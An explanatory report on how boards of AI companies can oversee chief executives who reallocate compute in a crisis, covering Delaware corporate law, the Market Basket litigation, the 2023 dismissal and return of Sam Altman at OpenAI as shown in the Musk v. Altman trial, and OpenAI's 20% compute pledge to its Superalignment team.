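# Board authority and chief executive accountability when AI companies reallocate resources in a crisis

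## What a board can do when a chief executive must act quickly

AI companies divide a limited supply of money, staff and compute (computing power, mostly specialised chips in data centres) among training new models, running existing ones for customers, safety research and other work. In an emergency, such as a security breach, a cash shortage or a rival's unexpected release, someone, usually the chief executive, has to reallocate these resources within days or hours, and may also have to stop a training run or hold back a product. The board of directors is legally responsible for the company, but it meets only every few weeks or months and may not learn of the decision until afterwards.

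Since 2023, such decisions have caused disputes or drawn public scrutiny at OpenAI, Stability AI, Tesla and Anthropic. Much of the relevant law comes from the US state of Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated and where Tesla was incorporated until 2024.

### Directors, officers and stockholders

In an ordinary company, the stockholders elect the directors, the directors appoint and supervise the chief executive, and the chief executive runs daily operations. Section 141(a) of Delaware's General Corporation Law places a corporation's business under the management or direction of its board unless the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise. The word "direction" allows the board to leave daily management to officers. According to a textbook on Open Casebook, stockholders have no right to run the business day to day, however much of it they own.

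Stockholders can change the directors. Under section 141(k), the holders of a majority of the voting shares can generally remove a director with or without cause. A charter may also let the holders of one class of stock elect certain directors, and then only those holders can remove those directors without cause. A parent organisation or a trust can use such shares to choose a company's board even when other people have most of the money at stake, as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust does.

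A chief executive can also hold the voting power. A controlled company is a listed company in which one person or group holds more than half the votes for directors, and US stock exchanges exempt such companies from some of their rules on board independence. Delaware's term "controlling stockholder" is wider, because under section 144(e) it also covers a person with at least a third of the votes whose managerial authority gives them power equivalent to a majority holder's. It is hard for directors to overrule a chief executive who has a majority of the votes, because that chief executive can replace them.

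### The board's levers

Litigation over the chief executive of Market Basket, a New England supermarket chain with almost $8 billion in annual revenue, left an unusually detailed record of a board trying one measure after another. Arthur T. Demoulas owned 28.4% of the stock, and each of his three sisters owned 20.4%. He ran the business profitably and saw little need for a board; in 2012 he told the directors, "There's only one boss in the company." Between 2019 and 2023 the sisters used their combined majority to install three outside directors on a board of five. Those directors dismissed him in September 2025, and Vice Chancellor Laster (2026) upheld the dismissal in *DSM Holdco, Inc. v. Demoulas* in April 2026.

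Approving the budget is the slowest way for a board to control resource allocation, meaning the division of compute, money and staff. A budget covers the next quarter or year, and the people who write it probably won't have foreseen the emergency. The board also depends on the chief executive to produce one. In August 2024 the Market Basket directors gave Demoulas a written list of requests that included forward-looking annual and quarterly budgets. He made encouraging remarks about the list in January 2025, but Laster found that nothing happened afterward.

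A board can demand information and in principle get an answer the same day, but the chief executive controls the staff who have the answers. When one Market Basket director asked to hear from the "Head Merchant", Demoulas telephoned to say that he himself was the head merchant. Another director then sent him the names of four executives he could bring to the next meeting, and he brought none of them. Demoulas's personal lawyer served as corporate secretary and generally drafted the minutes to protect management. Delaware law gives directors limited encouragement to push harder, since section 141(e) protects those who rely in good faith on what officers tell them.

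A requirement of prior consent, by contrast, makes the chief executive wait for the board. The Market Basket list would have required board approval before the company committed to any capital project above $10 million. Investors often obtain similar rights by contract. In *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.*, Vice Chancellor Cook (2026) described the rights that two lenders acquired over MPower Financing, which lends to international students. MPower needs written consent from both lenders before it issues stock, borrows more, merges, changes its corporate documents or the size of its board, hires or fires management employees, or starts bankruptcy proceedings.

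The MPower list covers new obligations and changes of control but not the use of resources a company already has, which is a major gap for AI companies. A limit on capital projects also wouldn't apply if a chief executive moved thousands of chips from one research team to another, because the company would be buying nothing. A board that wants to approve such moves needs consent rights that explicitly mention compute.

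Reversal power is the legal right to stop or undo an executive's decision. A right to be told of the decision is weaker, and dismissing the executive afterwards leaves the decision in effect until somebody changes it. A full board normally has reversal power over internal matters, because officers work under its direction. A parent organisation, an investor or a committee has only the power granted by law, the charter or a contract. For example, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can require the company to halt a model's release.

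A board can use this power within hours. Under the default rules of section 141, a majority of the directors makes a quorum, a majority of those present decides, and directors may attend by telephone. They can also act without a meeting, but only if all of them consent in writing or electronically, so a chief executive with a board seat can block that route by refusing consent. The board can avoid this problem by delegating most of its powers to a committee of one or more directors. The three outside directors at Market Basket formed a committee so that Demoulas's remaining ally on the board would not hear their deliberations. A board cannot cancel the company's obligations to outsiders by resolution. If the chief executive has signed a valid contract for chips, the company may have to pay the supplier damages to reverse the decision.

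The legal act of dismissing a chief executive is quick. The directors suspended Demoulas in spring 2025, hired a law firm to investigate and tried mediation. On 9 September they met by Zoom and removed him with immediate effect, which the bylaws let them do without giving a cause.

Making a dismissal last is harder. An earlier Market Basket board fired Demoulas in June 2014 for withholding information. Employees walked out, customers boycotted the chain, many suppliers stopped filling orders and eventually every store closed. The company lost hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue and came close to bankruptcy. By August, Demoulas and his sisters had agreed to buy out the rival branch of the family for $1.6 billion, and he returned as chief executive. A similar reversal happened faster at OpenAI, whose board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and had him back within days. Having learned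 from 2014, the 2025 Market Basket directors suspended Demoulas first, partly because they had heard rumours of another walkout.

### Why courts seldom punish a hasty decision

Directors and officers owe the company fiduciary duties, which are legal duties to act with care and loyalty. Under the business judgment rule, courts presume that directors acted on adequate information, in good faith and in the honest belief that they were serving the company. Unless a challenger rebuts one of those presumptions, the court asks only whether the decision was rational, not whether it was right. Laster, borrowing from an earlier opinion, called this "something as close to non-review as our law contemplates."

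*The Delaware Way*, a guide on the state's corporate law website, gives the usual justification that directors must constantly make decisions and cannot spend unlimited time on each. Rational stockholders also would not want them to avoid good risks for fear of a later lawsuit. Courts consider how long directors had, what they read and whether they took expert advice. But a breach of the duty of care typically requires gross negligence, which Cook described as "akin to recklessness" in this setting.

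Courts have occasionally held directors liable for acting in haste. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court did so after directors approved the sale of their company at a two-hour meeting with almost no documents. The legislature responded the next year with section 102(b)(7), which lets a charter free directors from damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty or bad faith. Since 2022 a charter can also give senior officers a narrower version of this protection, which does not cover claims by the company itself or by stockholders suing on its behalf. Chief executives therefore remain somewhat more exposed than directors to damages for recklessness.

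Where a charter contains such a clause, a stockholder seeking damages from directors must show that they did something worse than act quickly. In *Lyondell Chemical Co. v. Ryan* (Berger, 2009), the trial court had criticised directors for selling a chemical company in less than a week. The Supreme Court ruled for the directors, holding that an imperfect effort is very different from knowingly making no effort at all.

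If most of the directors who approve a transaction stand to gain from it, the defendants may have to prove that both the process and the price were fair. They may have to prove the same for a transaction with a controlling stockholder, although section 144 now protects many of these transactions if a properly informed committee of disinterested directors approves them in good faith and without gross negligence. A chief executive who moves chips between two projects of one company therefore faces much less legal risk than one who sends them to another company that he owns.

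The business judgment rule applies to decisions a board makes. When a board fails to make one, Delaware courts apply the duty of oversight, which the Court of Chancery set out in 1996 in a case about the health-care company Caremark. Directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings the company's central risks to their attention, and they must not consciously ignore that system once it is in place.

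Chief Justice Strine (2019), in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, applied the duty to Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products carried the bacterium listeria and killed three people. According to the complaint, managers received ten positive listeria tests during 2014, but the board's minutes for that year recorded none of them. The board had no committee on food safety and no schedule for discussing it. When it met on 19 February 2015, days after Texas officials had reported contamination, it still did not discuss listeria. The company began a limited recall four days later. After learning of the recall, the directors left the response to management instead of holding frequent emergency meetings, and in late March, as the recall widened, they passed a resolution supporting the chief executive. The Supreme Court allowed the suit to proceed, ruling on the allegations rather than on proven facts.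 Under the standard it applied, a board that makes no effort to learn about a risk "intrinsically critical" to the business may have acted in bad faith, and a section 102(b)(7) clause does not protect directors who act in bad faith.

In 2023 the Court of Chancery extended the duty of oversight to officers, in a case against McDonald's former head of human resources over sexual harassment at the company. Officers must gather information about the areas they run and report serious warnings upward. A chief executive runs the whole company, so it seems that one who learned that a reallocation had left a grave safety problem unattended would have to tell the board.

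Plaintiffs rarely win these cases. Strine stressed that courts do not judge how well a reporting system worked, and noted the dismissal of a suit against Citigroup's directors after the bank lost billions of dollars on subprime mortgages. By that reasoning, a board that monitored compute spending badly would probably avoid liability, but one that had arranged no reports on dangerous behaviour by the company's models would look more like Blue Bell's board.

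### Public benefit corporations and nonprofits

OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies with a public purpose written into their charters. Section 365(a) of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* provisions requires directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the company's public purpose. The statute doesn't specify how much weight each should get, so a board could cite it to support moving compute from a profitable product to safety research, or the reverse.

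Section 365(b) then makes the balance very hard to challenge. Directors satisfy their duties if their decision is informed and disinterested and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve." They owe no duty to the intended beneficiaries of the public purpose. Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balance, and together they must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. For a PBC worth $100 billion, the threshold would be $2 billion if the company were private but only $2 million if it were listed.

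PBCs have become common, including in AI, but the law firm Weil notes that court decisions on their directors' duties remain scarce. *Drakes Landing* is one of the few, and it concerned an emergency. MPower, a PBC, had to hold $17 million in cash by 31 January 2025 under its debt terms. Two lenders offered $20 million on condition that they could convert nearly $109 million of existing debt into stock, at a final price of $2.25 a share; investors had paid $15.50 in 2021. The lenders' combined stake would rise from about 25% to nearly 85%. Holders of more than half the stock wrote to the board asking for a vote but did not get one. A committee of three independent directors approved the deal on 28 March, eight weeks after the board first considered it.

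Cook dismissed the stockholders' suit in July 2026. He held that PBC directors, unlike directors of an ordinary Delaware company, have no duty to seek the best price for stockholders when they sell control, because that duty would contradict the balancing requirement. He left open whether courts should still review a sale of control by a PBC for reasonableness. The plaintiffs would have lost either way. They conceded that the committee was independent and that they had no evidence of gross negligence. They complained only of a poor search for better offers, which concerns the stockholders' financial interests but not the other two interests that directors must balance. They had also never used their right to inspect the company's records, so they could not show what the committee had failed to consider. The decision suggests that a PBC board in a crisis is fairly safe if it uses disinterested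 directors, takes advice and keeps a record.

A nonprofit has no stockholders to balance against its mission. The Delaware Supreme Court held in *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991) that a charity's directors have a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets, although courts otherwise review their decisions much as they do those of business directors. The law firm Morris James, summarising *Gassis v. Corkery* (2014), describes duties that a charity's board owes to its beneficiaries. Section 365(b) rules out such duties to the beneficiaries of a PBC's public purpose. The state attorney general usually enforces the duties of a charity's directors. In an emergency, nonprofit directors may therefore accept a heavy loss for investors in a subsidiary if they honestly believe the mission requires it. PBC directors may make the same decision, but they must take the investors' loss into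 account.

### What a late decision can still undo

A board that steps in after the fact can return chips to their old project, reassign staff who have not resigned, and have engineers resume an interrupted training run from a saved copy. It cannot undo a release of model weights, the numbers that training produces and that make a model work, because anyone can keep and run a copy once the company publishes them. It also usually cannot recover money already paid to a supplier.

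Compute belongs partly in both groups because the board can redirect future chip time but cannot recover time already used. Suppose a chief executive moves 100,000 chips from safety research to a product, and each chip costs $2 an hour, for a total of $4.8 million a day. If the board meets every 90 days and the move comes just after a meeting, the directors may not review it until the product team has used $432 million of chip time. That figure is the value of the computing that the safety researchers did not get. It is not necessarily extra spending, since the company might have paid for the chips anyway.

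Other arrangements give the following results in the same hypothetical company:

| When the board reviews the move | Days elapsed | Chip time already used |
|---|---|---|
| Next regular meeting, move made just after the last one | 90 | $432 million |
| Next regular meeting, move made halfway between two | 45 | $216 million |
| When the chip time used reaches $50 million | about 10.4 | $50 million |
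| Emergency meeting within 72 hours | 3 | $14.4 million |
| Before the move, under a consent requirement | 0 | none |

The $50 million threshold works only if somebody adds up the hours and reports them. It must also apply to the combined total of related moves, or a chief executive could stay under it by shifting 10,000 chips at a time. Basing the consent requirement on the expected total avoids the need for a running count. A plan to use all the chips for 90 days has an expected total above $50 million, so the board must approve it before the chief executive moves any chips.

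If the chief executive needs the board's prior consent and the directors take two days to meet, $9.6 million of chip time stays where the chief executive thinks it is least useful. Two days may also be far too long if the emergency is an intruder in the company's systems. A compromise is to let the chief executive act at once and have the reallocation lapse after 72 hours unless the board approves it. That caps the unreviewed use at $14.4 million, and the reallocation ends if the board fails to meet. The same rule would be useless for publishing model weights, because a release cannot be undone and the board has to decide beforehand.

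## The OpenAI board's dismissal and reinstatement of Sam Altman in 2023

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise capital, and the nonprofit's board controlled both. On 17 November 2023 that board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Four days later it agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

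Most of the detailed evidence about those days comes from *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit tried in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026. Elon Musk, a co-founder who left OpenAI's board in 2018, accused Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, of turning a charity into a business to enrich themselves. Musk's lawyers used the dismissal to question Altman's honesty, while OpenAI's lawyers pointed to the old board's haste and inexperience. Some witnesses had a lot of money at stake. According to the Financial Times' *Satya Nadella says the attempt to remove Sam Altman from OpenAI*, the former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever valued his share of OpenAI at $7 billion, and Microsoft, whose chief executive Satya Nadella also testified, owned about 27% of OpenAI.

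### What the directors knew

OpenAI's board had six members in early November 2023. Brockman, the chair, ran the company with Altman, and Sutskever was its chief scientist. OpenAI (2023) described the other three as independent directors without equity: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Removing Altman required a majority of four votes, so if Brockman sided with him, all four other directors had to vote for removal.

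The *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* covers part of his sworn testimony from October 2025. Sutskever had considered Altman's removal for at least a year, but he waited because it did not seem feasible until several directors left in quick succession and the majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam."

The directors' main complaint was that they could not find out what the company was doing. Toner, who joined the board in late 2021, testified by video that she learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on Twitter (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*). She was not surprised, because she was used to the board hearing little, and she concluded that Altman did not want to help it oversee him. Shivon Zilis, a director from 2020 to 2023, said the entire board had objected that the company launched ChatGPT without telling them.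 Zilis has four children with Musk and works for one of his companies, so her evidence alone might not count for much, but it matches Toner's on this point.

Toner also testified that Altman did not give the board candid and complete information about safety risks. Two of her examples, reported in Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman*, involved the Deployment Safety Board, a body that OpenAI and Microsoft had created to review risky models before release. In one, the directors learned that Microsoft had released a version of an OpenAI model without that body's approval. In the other, OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023 without a review, and Altman told the directors that it did not need one.

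McCauley had joined the board in 2018, "cautiously optimistic" about a nonprofit structure that she thought could resist pressure from investors. She testified that the structure depended on executives keeping the board informed, and that she and her colleagues came to doubt what Altman told them. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that she described resistance to oversight, lies and "repeated crisis events" arising from his behaviour. According to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, she testified that in one instance Altman had misled another director about her intentions on removing Toner from the board.

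Toner's place on the board had come into question because of a paper she co-wrote in October 2023, which mentioned criticism of OpenAI's safeguards. The US Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company at the time, and Altman told her he was concerned about the paper. Sutskever remembered it as praising OpenAI's rival Anthropic, and thought it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish it. At one point he supported asking her to leave the board.

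Altman denied deceiving anyone. The Mendocino Voice reported that he attributed the conflict to miscommunication and a loss of trust, and would not concede that the board had fired him for lying. In testimony covered by ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, he said, "I was not trying to deceive the board," and criticised how the directors had handled his removal. He also said that he had disclosed conflicts arising from his outside investments and stood aside from decisions where appropriate. Zilis's testimony supports him in one case, a proposed deal with Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which Altman and Brockman had invested. She disliked the deal but confirmed that both had told the board of their interest and had not voted.

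Other allegations came from inside the company. The independent directors, probably at D'Angelo's suggestion, asked Sutskever for supporting evidence, and he wrote them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He sent it as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions.

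Most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and Sutskever had checked very little of what she told him. He claimed in one passage that Altman had lost an earlier job, running the start-up investor Y Combinator, for similar behaviour. Murati had heard this from Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive, but Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. In another passage, he accused Altman of lying to Murati about what a colleague, Jason Kwon, thought of the safety review for GPT-4 Turbo, but he hadn't spoken to Kwon either. By 2025 he accepted that he had not really known whether the model went through the review, or whether Altman had opposed one. He had suggested several people for the directors to interview but could not say whether anyone had interviewed them.

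These admissions weaken the memo more than they weaken the directors' own testimony. Toner knew firsthand how she had found out about ChatGPT, without relying on Murati's screenshots. The charge that Altman kept his board poorly informed is therefore better supported than the charge that he played his executives off against each other, because the board relied heavily on two of those executives for the second charge.

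Murati had put some of her complaints to Altman directly. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) quotes a September 2022 document in which she objected to "constant panic" and to continual pressure to change priorities and "shuffle around people and projects." This was a complaint about resource allocation from the executive who had to carry it out. She stood by it in her testimony but called her concerns "completely management related." She had wanted Altman to lead more clearly, and after the dismissal she wanted him back.

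### From the vote to the agreement

On Thursday 16 November, Toner, Sutskever, D'Angelo and McCauley signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Murati interim chief executive. A board normally has to be unanimous to act in writing without a meeting, so presumably either OpenAI's rules let a majority do so or the four were recording a decision they had already made at a meeting.

On Friday 17 November, the directors told Altman by video call that he was dismissed, then announced it. They said that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board," which had made it harder for them to do their job, and that they had lost confidence in him, but they gave no examples. Brockman lost his board seat and the chairmanship. He was to stay on as president under Murati but quit the same day. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) noted reports of three further departures,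 including that of Jakub Pachocki, the director of research.

On Saturday 18 or Sunday 19 November, according to Sutskever, the directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He did not know whether Toner or Anthropic had approached the other first. Anthropic's leaders were enthusiastic but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended very quickly. Sutskever opposed the merger, but he recalled that Toner was the most supportive director and that none of the others were opposed.

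At another meeting after the dismissal, executives warned the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman came back, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that it would be consistent. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but he did not think this was such a case.

Murati, the interim chief executive, had moved to rehire Altman. On Sunday 19 November, the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video streaming site Twitch. It also issued a second statement, which Murati refused to sign, saying that it "firmly stands by its decision." But the board had not entirely ruled out Altman's return. D'Angelo was looking for an arrangement that his colleagues might accept, and Altman said the directors had been telling him all weekend that they wanted him back.

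Murati and Altman exchanged 78 text messages between Sunday evening and Monday morning. When he asked how things were going, she answered, "Directionally very bad." Altman offered to walk away if that would help. He also asked whether it was time to send the board a letter from the employees. Murati told him it wouldn't matter, because the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and did not want him in control of AGI.

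On Monday 20 November, employees went ahead with the letter, threatening to join a new Microsoft subsidiary under Altman and Brockman if the board did not meet their demands. Murati was the first signatory, and Sutskever also signed. That morning Murati told Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, that they were "close to having the board resign."

The board agreed to rehire Altman and Brockman on Tuesday 21 November. The news came out late that evening in California, when it was already Wednesday on the US East Coast.

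OpenAI published the terms a week later. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair of a three-person board with Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, and D'Angelo, the only director to stay. Murati returned as chief technology officer. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer on the board, and two of the directors were to oversee an independent review of what had happened.

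Altman returned without his board seat, but he had set conditions for the board that would supervise him. He testified that he had agreed to "run back into the burning building" only if the old board left and a new one came in that was stable and "would work with me."

### Why the decision did not last

No law required the directors to reinstate Altman. With Altman and Brockman gone, the board had four members, and after Sutskever changed sides, the other three could still outvote him. The nonprofit had no stockholders who could replace them. The directors were free to appoint any chief executive they liked, but they could not make anyone work for that person.

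#### The staff letter

More than 750 employees signed, according to Field. Particle News' *Nadella backs OpenAI's profit pivot as Sutskever details case against Altman* reports that 95% of staff threatened to quit. Together, these figures imply a workforce of roughly 790. If even half of the signatories had left, the board would have controlled a company with too few people to run its services or train its next model.

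Altman wrote on his return that OpenAI had not lost a single employee, so it is impossible to say how many would have carried out the threat to leave. The letter was not entirely spontaneous. McCauley testified that she and other directors heard Altman and Brockman were telephoning staff to say there had been "an evil coup", and the text messages show Altman discussing when to send the letter. But employees had their own reasons to sign, and the signatories included people who had supplied the case against Altman. In the letter, they objected to the process and to Murati's removal as interim chief executive within two days of her appointment.

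Sutskever had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way," a serious misjudgement for a director who also worked there. He said he reversed his position to try to stop the instability from destroying OpenAI. He called this "a Hail Mary," according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v Altman day 9 Microsoft OpenAI witnesses defend evolving partnership* (2026).

#### Microsoft's job offer

Nadella offered to hire Altman, Brockman and everyone else at OpenAI, so employees who threatened to resign did not have to worry about their next job. He testified that Microsoft had begun preparing a backup plan within 24 hours of the dismissal, The American Bazaar reported. He wanted to keep the group together and prevent it from going to Google, Musk or a new start-up. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he said, as quoted in Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman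 feud*.

The offer also weakened the board's mission-based argument. A director might accept OpenAI's collapse if it kept dangerous technology away from careless people. But if the staff moved to Microsoft together, they would continue much the same work under Altman, in a company that answered to ordinary shareholders and had no nonprofit overseeing it.

#### The employee share sale

OpenAI's employees also had a financial reason to want the company intact. Press reports in the autumn of 2023 described a plan for investors led by Thrive Capital to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. A collapse would have ended the deal and made the shares worth far less.

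It is hard to tell how much this mattered. Musk's lawyer asked Sutskever whether, on the Saturday after the dismissal, he had been concerned about losing his equity. Sutskever said he had not, and his lawyer told him not to state what it was worth. One executive's denial is weak evidence about several hundred other people. The sale might explain why a typical employee signed, but it is a weaker explanation for why Murati and Sutskever changed course, since both said they feared the company would fall apart.

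#### Dependence on Microsoft's compute

By 2023 Microsoft had committed $13 billion to OpenAI in three investments, built supercomputers for it and supplied its cloud computing. It held a licence to OpenAI's technology and a right to take part in "major decisions" affecting how OpenAI commercialised it. These arrangements gave Microsoft no vote on OpenAI's chief executive. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, learned of Altman's dismissal when it happened and thought a director should have contacted him first.

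In his testimony, Nadella talked about hiring people and reassuring customers. Even without a threat from him, OpenAI's directors could see that their supply of compute was a problem. To carry on without Microsoft, the board would have had to find another supplier with comparable machines while most of OpenAI's engineers were threatening to leave. Microsoft already had the machines and the licence, and needed only to hire the people.

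During the crisis, Nadella told an interviewer that Microsoft was "below them, above them and around them." At the trial, he said he had been talking about technology and reassuring customers that it would not disappear if OpenAI collapsed. Zilis took the remark to mean complete control and called it terrifying. Nadella's emails from 2022 make the relationship look less one-sided. Before the largest investment, he had worried that Microsoft was spending heavily while OpenAI held all the intellectual property. Microsoft could not easily do without OpenAI's researchers, which gave Nadella a strong reason to intervene.

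#### The board's failure to explain itself

Nadella agreed under questioning that a lack of candour would be grounds to fire a chief executive, but he never got "a specific answer" when he asked the directors why they had fired Altman. He called the affair "amateur city" and guessed that jealousy or poor communication lay behind it. This description of the board suited him because he had decided to support Altman. Still, the directors needed his help more than any other outsider's, and they gave him little to weigh against Altman's account.

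The directors did have examples. Toner could have described how she learned about ChatGPT, which would not have exposed anyone. Much of the other material came from Murati and Sutskever and would have been hard to publish without revealing them as the sources. Toner testified that Murati "seemed totally uninterested" in telling her team that her own conversations with directors had contributed to the decision. Murati had told the board she would not serve as interim chief executive unless it could legitimise what it had done. Toner said Murati "was waiting to see which way the wind would blow" and did not realise "that she was the wind", meaning that Murati could have legitimised the decision herself.

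Murati gave a different account in her deposition, according to Robertson and colleagues. She said the board had not followed a process people could trust or been open about its reasons, and that OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart." Her criticisms of Altman and her support for his return could both have been sincere. The directors appointed her without first making sure she would defend their decision, and within two days she was working to reverse it.

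### The verdict and the WilmerHale review

The jury in *Musk v. Altman* returned its verdict on 18 May 2026 after two hours of deliberation. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that the nine jurors found Musk had sued too late. Their finding was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) reported that the jurors answered only the verdict form's questions about time limits. Musk said he would appeal.

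The jury therefore did not judge the dismissal in its verdict. Whether each claim met its time limit depended on whether the harm Musk alleged had occurred before a date in August 2021, November 2021 or August 2022, all more than a year before the board acted. Jurors heard about the dismissal as evidence of how Altman behaved and how well the nonprofit could supervise him, but they did not have to decide whether Toner, McCauley or Altman was telling the truth.

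The settlement required a review of the dismissal, which was the only formal inquiry into the dismissal itself. A committee of two directors, Taylor and Summers, hired the law firm WilmerHale in December 2023. The firm's lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including members of the old board. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024.

WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust between Altman and the board. It found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors, customers or business partners. It considered that the board's announcement accurately stated the directors' reasons. The directors had expected the change to ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. The firm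 criticised them for acting on a shortened timetable, without warning important stakeholders, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. It concluded that they had acted within their "broad discretion" but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal."

That last phrase is not an acquittal, because a board may dismiss a chief executive in whom it has lost confidence even when nothing obliges it to. WilmerHale's summary contains no finding on whether Altman lied. Taylor told reporters that the review had also found that the old board acted in good faith (OODA Loop, *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster*, 2024). OpenAI left the phrase "in good faith" out of its written summary.

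Toner's testimony is in some tension with the finding on safety, but her claim was that directors could not rely on what Altman told them about safety, not that a particular product was dangerous. That fits a breakdown in trust, and it is still a serious matter for a board whose mission concerns the safe development of AI.

OpenAI never published the full report, so outsiders cannot see which allegations the lawyers checked or what Altman said in reply. Zilis testified that this troubled her more than anything else about the affair. Taylor and Summers also owed their seats to the agreement that had brought Altman back. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt their independence, though he was too far removed from the investigation to vouch for it. After receiving the findings, the board expressed full confidence in Altman and Brockman and restored Altman's seat. It also tightened its conflict-of-interest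 policy and set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline.

### Was the board right but unprepared, or did it misuse its power?

Supporters of the board can point to a good reason for acting. A nonprofit board overseeing a fast-moving company depends on its chief executive for information, and several directors independently concluded that they could not trust what Altman told them. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid to testify, said that a board should not tolerate incomplete or unreliable information from its chief executive, though he was assuming that Musk's lawyers could prove their facts. Nadella, who wanted Altman back, agreed that a lack of candour could justify a dismissal.

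There is more evidence that the board was unprepared. Sutskever himself called the process "rushed" and blamed the directors' inexperience and poor legal advice. In 2025, Market Basket's directors suspended their chief executive and commissioned an investigation before dismissing him. OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman without taking either step, relying on their own experience and a memo that nobody had checked.

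WilmerHale accepted that the board had the legal authority to dismiss Altman, so any argument that it misused its power must rest on other grounds. The directors' motives are open to more doubt. There had recently been talk of removing Toner, and Sutskever believed that Altman had undermined him by telling him and Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run. Two of the four votes therefore came from people in a personal dispute with Altman. OpenAI's lawyer also questioned Sutskever about Toner's past connection with Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker associated with Holden Karnofsky, whose wife, Daniela Amodei, co-founded Anthropic. The dismissal would be hard to defend if the directors had intended it to hand OpenAI to a competitor.

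The testimony gives little support to that suspicion. The merger talks began after the vote and ended almost at once, and Sutskever, whose vote was essential, opposed them. He also had equity to lose if the company failed. Toner's remark about destroying OpenAI would sound reckless from the director of an ordinary company, but a charity's directors may put the mission ahead of a subsidiary's value. The practical weakness in her position was that the board had not shown how OpenAI's collapse would serve the mission if its staff moved to Microsoft.

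On this evidence, "right but unprepared" is closer to the truth, though "right" is only partly established. The directors had honest and substantial grounds for losing confidence in Altman. Whether he deliberately deceived them is much less certain, and the board made it harder to find out by never putting the allegations to him before the vote. This was unfair to Altman and deprived the directors of answers they might later have used to defend their decision.

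Secrecy protected the plan, because if Altman had learned of it and won over one of the four directors behind it, the board would have split three to three and he would have kept his job. But the directors could have kept the vote secret and still prepared for the hours after it. They could have written down the incidents they had witnessed, found an interim chief executive willing to defend the decision, and called Nadella before the announcement. They could also have suspended Altman with the same four votes and heard his side while he was away from the company. Some employees would probably have revolted anyway, but the board would have been asking them to wait for an investigation rather than accept a dismissal it would not explain.

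## OpenAI's promise of computing power for safety and its later shifts of resources

In July 2023, four months before the board dismissed Altman, OpenAI created a research team called Superalignment to find ways to control superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. OpenAI thought such AI could arrive within the decade. Sutskever and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, led the team. They planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then run it on vast amounts of compute.

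OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* promised superalignment work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years." OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team ten months later, and people familiar with the team said it had never received anything close to that share.

### What the 20% meant

The words "secured to date" limit the promise to a fifth of the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so it did not cover compute secured later. This limit was easy to miss, and the South China Morning Post, for example, reported that the work would take a fifth of OpenAI's computing power. The word "secured" was also unclear, since it could include machines that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received.

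The timing of the commitment was also unclear. According to Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, one person familiar with the team said OpenAI never explained whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or perhaps 1% or 2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth. There was also no agreed way to measure the amount. OpenAI did not promise all of the compute to Superalignment. It described the team as its main bet in basic research but expected many other teams to contribute.

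A rough calculation shows how much the size of the commitment depends on how the promise is read. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, put the company's compute at 0.2 gigawatts (GW) of electrical power in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) treats these as year-end figures. If the 2023 figure is used for the compute OpenAI had secured by July of that year, a fixed 20% is 0.04 GW.

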